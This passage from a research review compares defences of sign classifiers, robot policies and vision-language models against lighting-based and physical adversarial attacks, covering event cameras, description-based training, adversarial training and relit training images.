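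|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 75 lux | 65% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| 40 lux | 30% | 75% | 80% | 100% |
| 30 lux | 0% | 70% | 35% | 90% |
| 20 lux | 0% | 45% | 0% | 90% |

Low-light training alone was enough at 75 lux, but at 20 lux the camera-only model failed every time even with that training. The event camera did not reduce success at 100 lux, although one task is weak evidence that it has no drawbacks.

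The experiment tested darkness without an attacker. An event camera would probably help less against a shadow on a sign. As a car approaches, the shadow's edge moves across the sensor and registers as a change in brightness, just as a letter's edge does, so the camera still records the false contour.

### Training without attacked examples

Training sign classifiers on written descriptions is another way to cover several attacks, because the training uses no attacked pictures. MohajerAnsari and colleagues compared it with nine older defences on four networks, two datasets and three attacks (shadows, light spots and printed patches). It improved accuracy in all 24 combinations of network, dataset and attack, while each older defence lowered accuracy in at least one. Accuracy on clean signs rose in seven of the eight pairings of network and dataset and fell by 0.23 points in the other.

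Gains against printed patches were modest, from 1.9 to 7.9 points. In the physical test, the group photographed one patched speed limit sign from four distances. The four networks read it correctly in 6 of 16 cases with ordinary training and in 12 of 16 with the descriptions.

Some of the older defences made networks less accurate on clean signs. Random resizing and padding lowered accuracy on clean German signs by up to 22.6 points. Voting over copies of an image with random noise added, which is related to the smoothing method, cut one network's accuracy on clean American signs from 99.3% to 27.6%. It lowered accuracy by less than 4 points on the other seven combinations of network and dataset, so the large drop may be due to a failed run rather than a general weakness.

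The comparison excluded adversarial training because the group allowed only clean training pictures. That rule is reasonable for testing defences against unknown attacks, but it leaves out the method that worked best against spots in Hsiao and colleagues' experiments. The comparison therefore can't show which defence a carmaker should choose.

### Training vision-language models on relit images

Nobody appears to have trained a VLM on relit images and published its results on both ordinary photographs and a lighting attack. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) explains that existing defences for VLMs focus on fine-tuning CLIP on adversarial examples. Methods that rely on class labels tend to overfit to the training data, which weakens CLIP's zero-shot classification.

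In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP model on adversarial examples from the start, using web-scale data, and then did the same for a LLaVA model. Compared with earlier defended models, they report robustness gains of about 20% on ImageNet, 30% on captioning and 20% on question answering. They also report better zero-shot recognition than their baselines, so robustness need not reduce clean accuracy. But these results concern adversarial changes to images in general, and resistance to fine pixel changes may not carry over to a large shadow or a relit room.

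Research on lighting itself has mostly used other kinds of model. For *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation* (2026), researchers moved a virtual camera through 102,197 steps in simulated houses and rendered each view under ten lightings. They trained image encoders on these scenes and also made a version that used simple edits to brightness, contrast and colour, to test whether such edits can replace rendered light. Edits would be easier to apply to millions of photographs, because rendering needs a 3D scene.

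Robot experiments suggest that relit training images may not always be necessary. *RoboAug* (2026) reports tests of a robot model on ten tasks under 20 unfamiliar lighting conditions. The model's training varied the backgrounds but not the light. On one task, the model succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 30% for an earlier method. The training may have taught the model to focus on the object, which would help under any light that leaves the object recognisable.

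The limits of relighting models also restrict what a VLM could learn from their output. *UniRelight* (2025) can turn a daytime driving video into dusk or night, but it can't switch lamps in the scene on or off. Its output could prepare a VLM for ordinary changes in daylight, but not for a flashlight shone on a sign. IC-Light can add local light, but it also redraws the photograph, so a VLM trained on its images might learn to handle the redrawing instead of the light. Its performance could then improve greatly against ITA, which also uses IC-Light, without improving under a real lamp.

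Real lamps would make a better test, and *Physically-based Lighting Generation for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) provides a model for one. It compared robot policies trained with cropping alone, random colour changes, IC-Light pictures or pictures from its own relighting method. The comparison used 1,000 real trials under six unfamiliar lightings, including strong side shadows, a blue highlight and dim light. A similar test for VLMs could repeat the same questions about the same objects under each lamp and in normal light. It should include questions about colour, because a model can become robust to coloured light by ignoring colour, as SmolVLA did.
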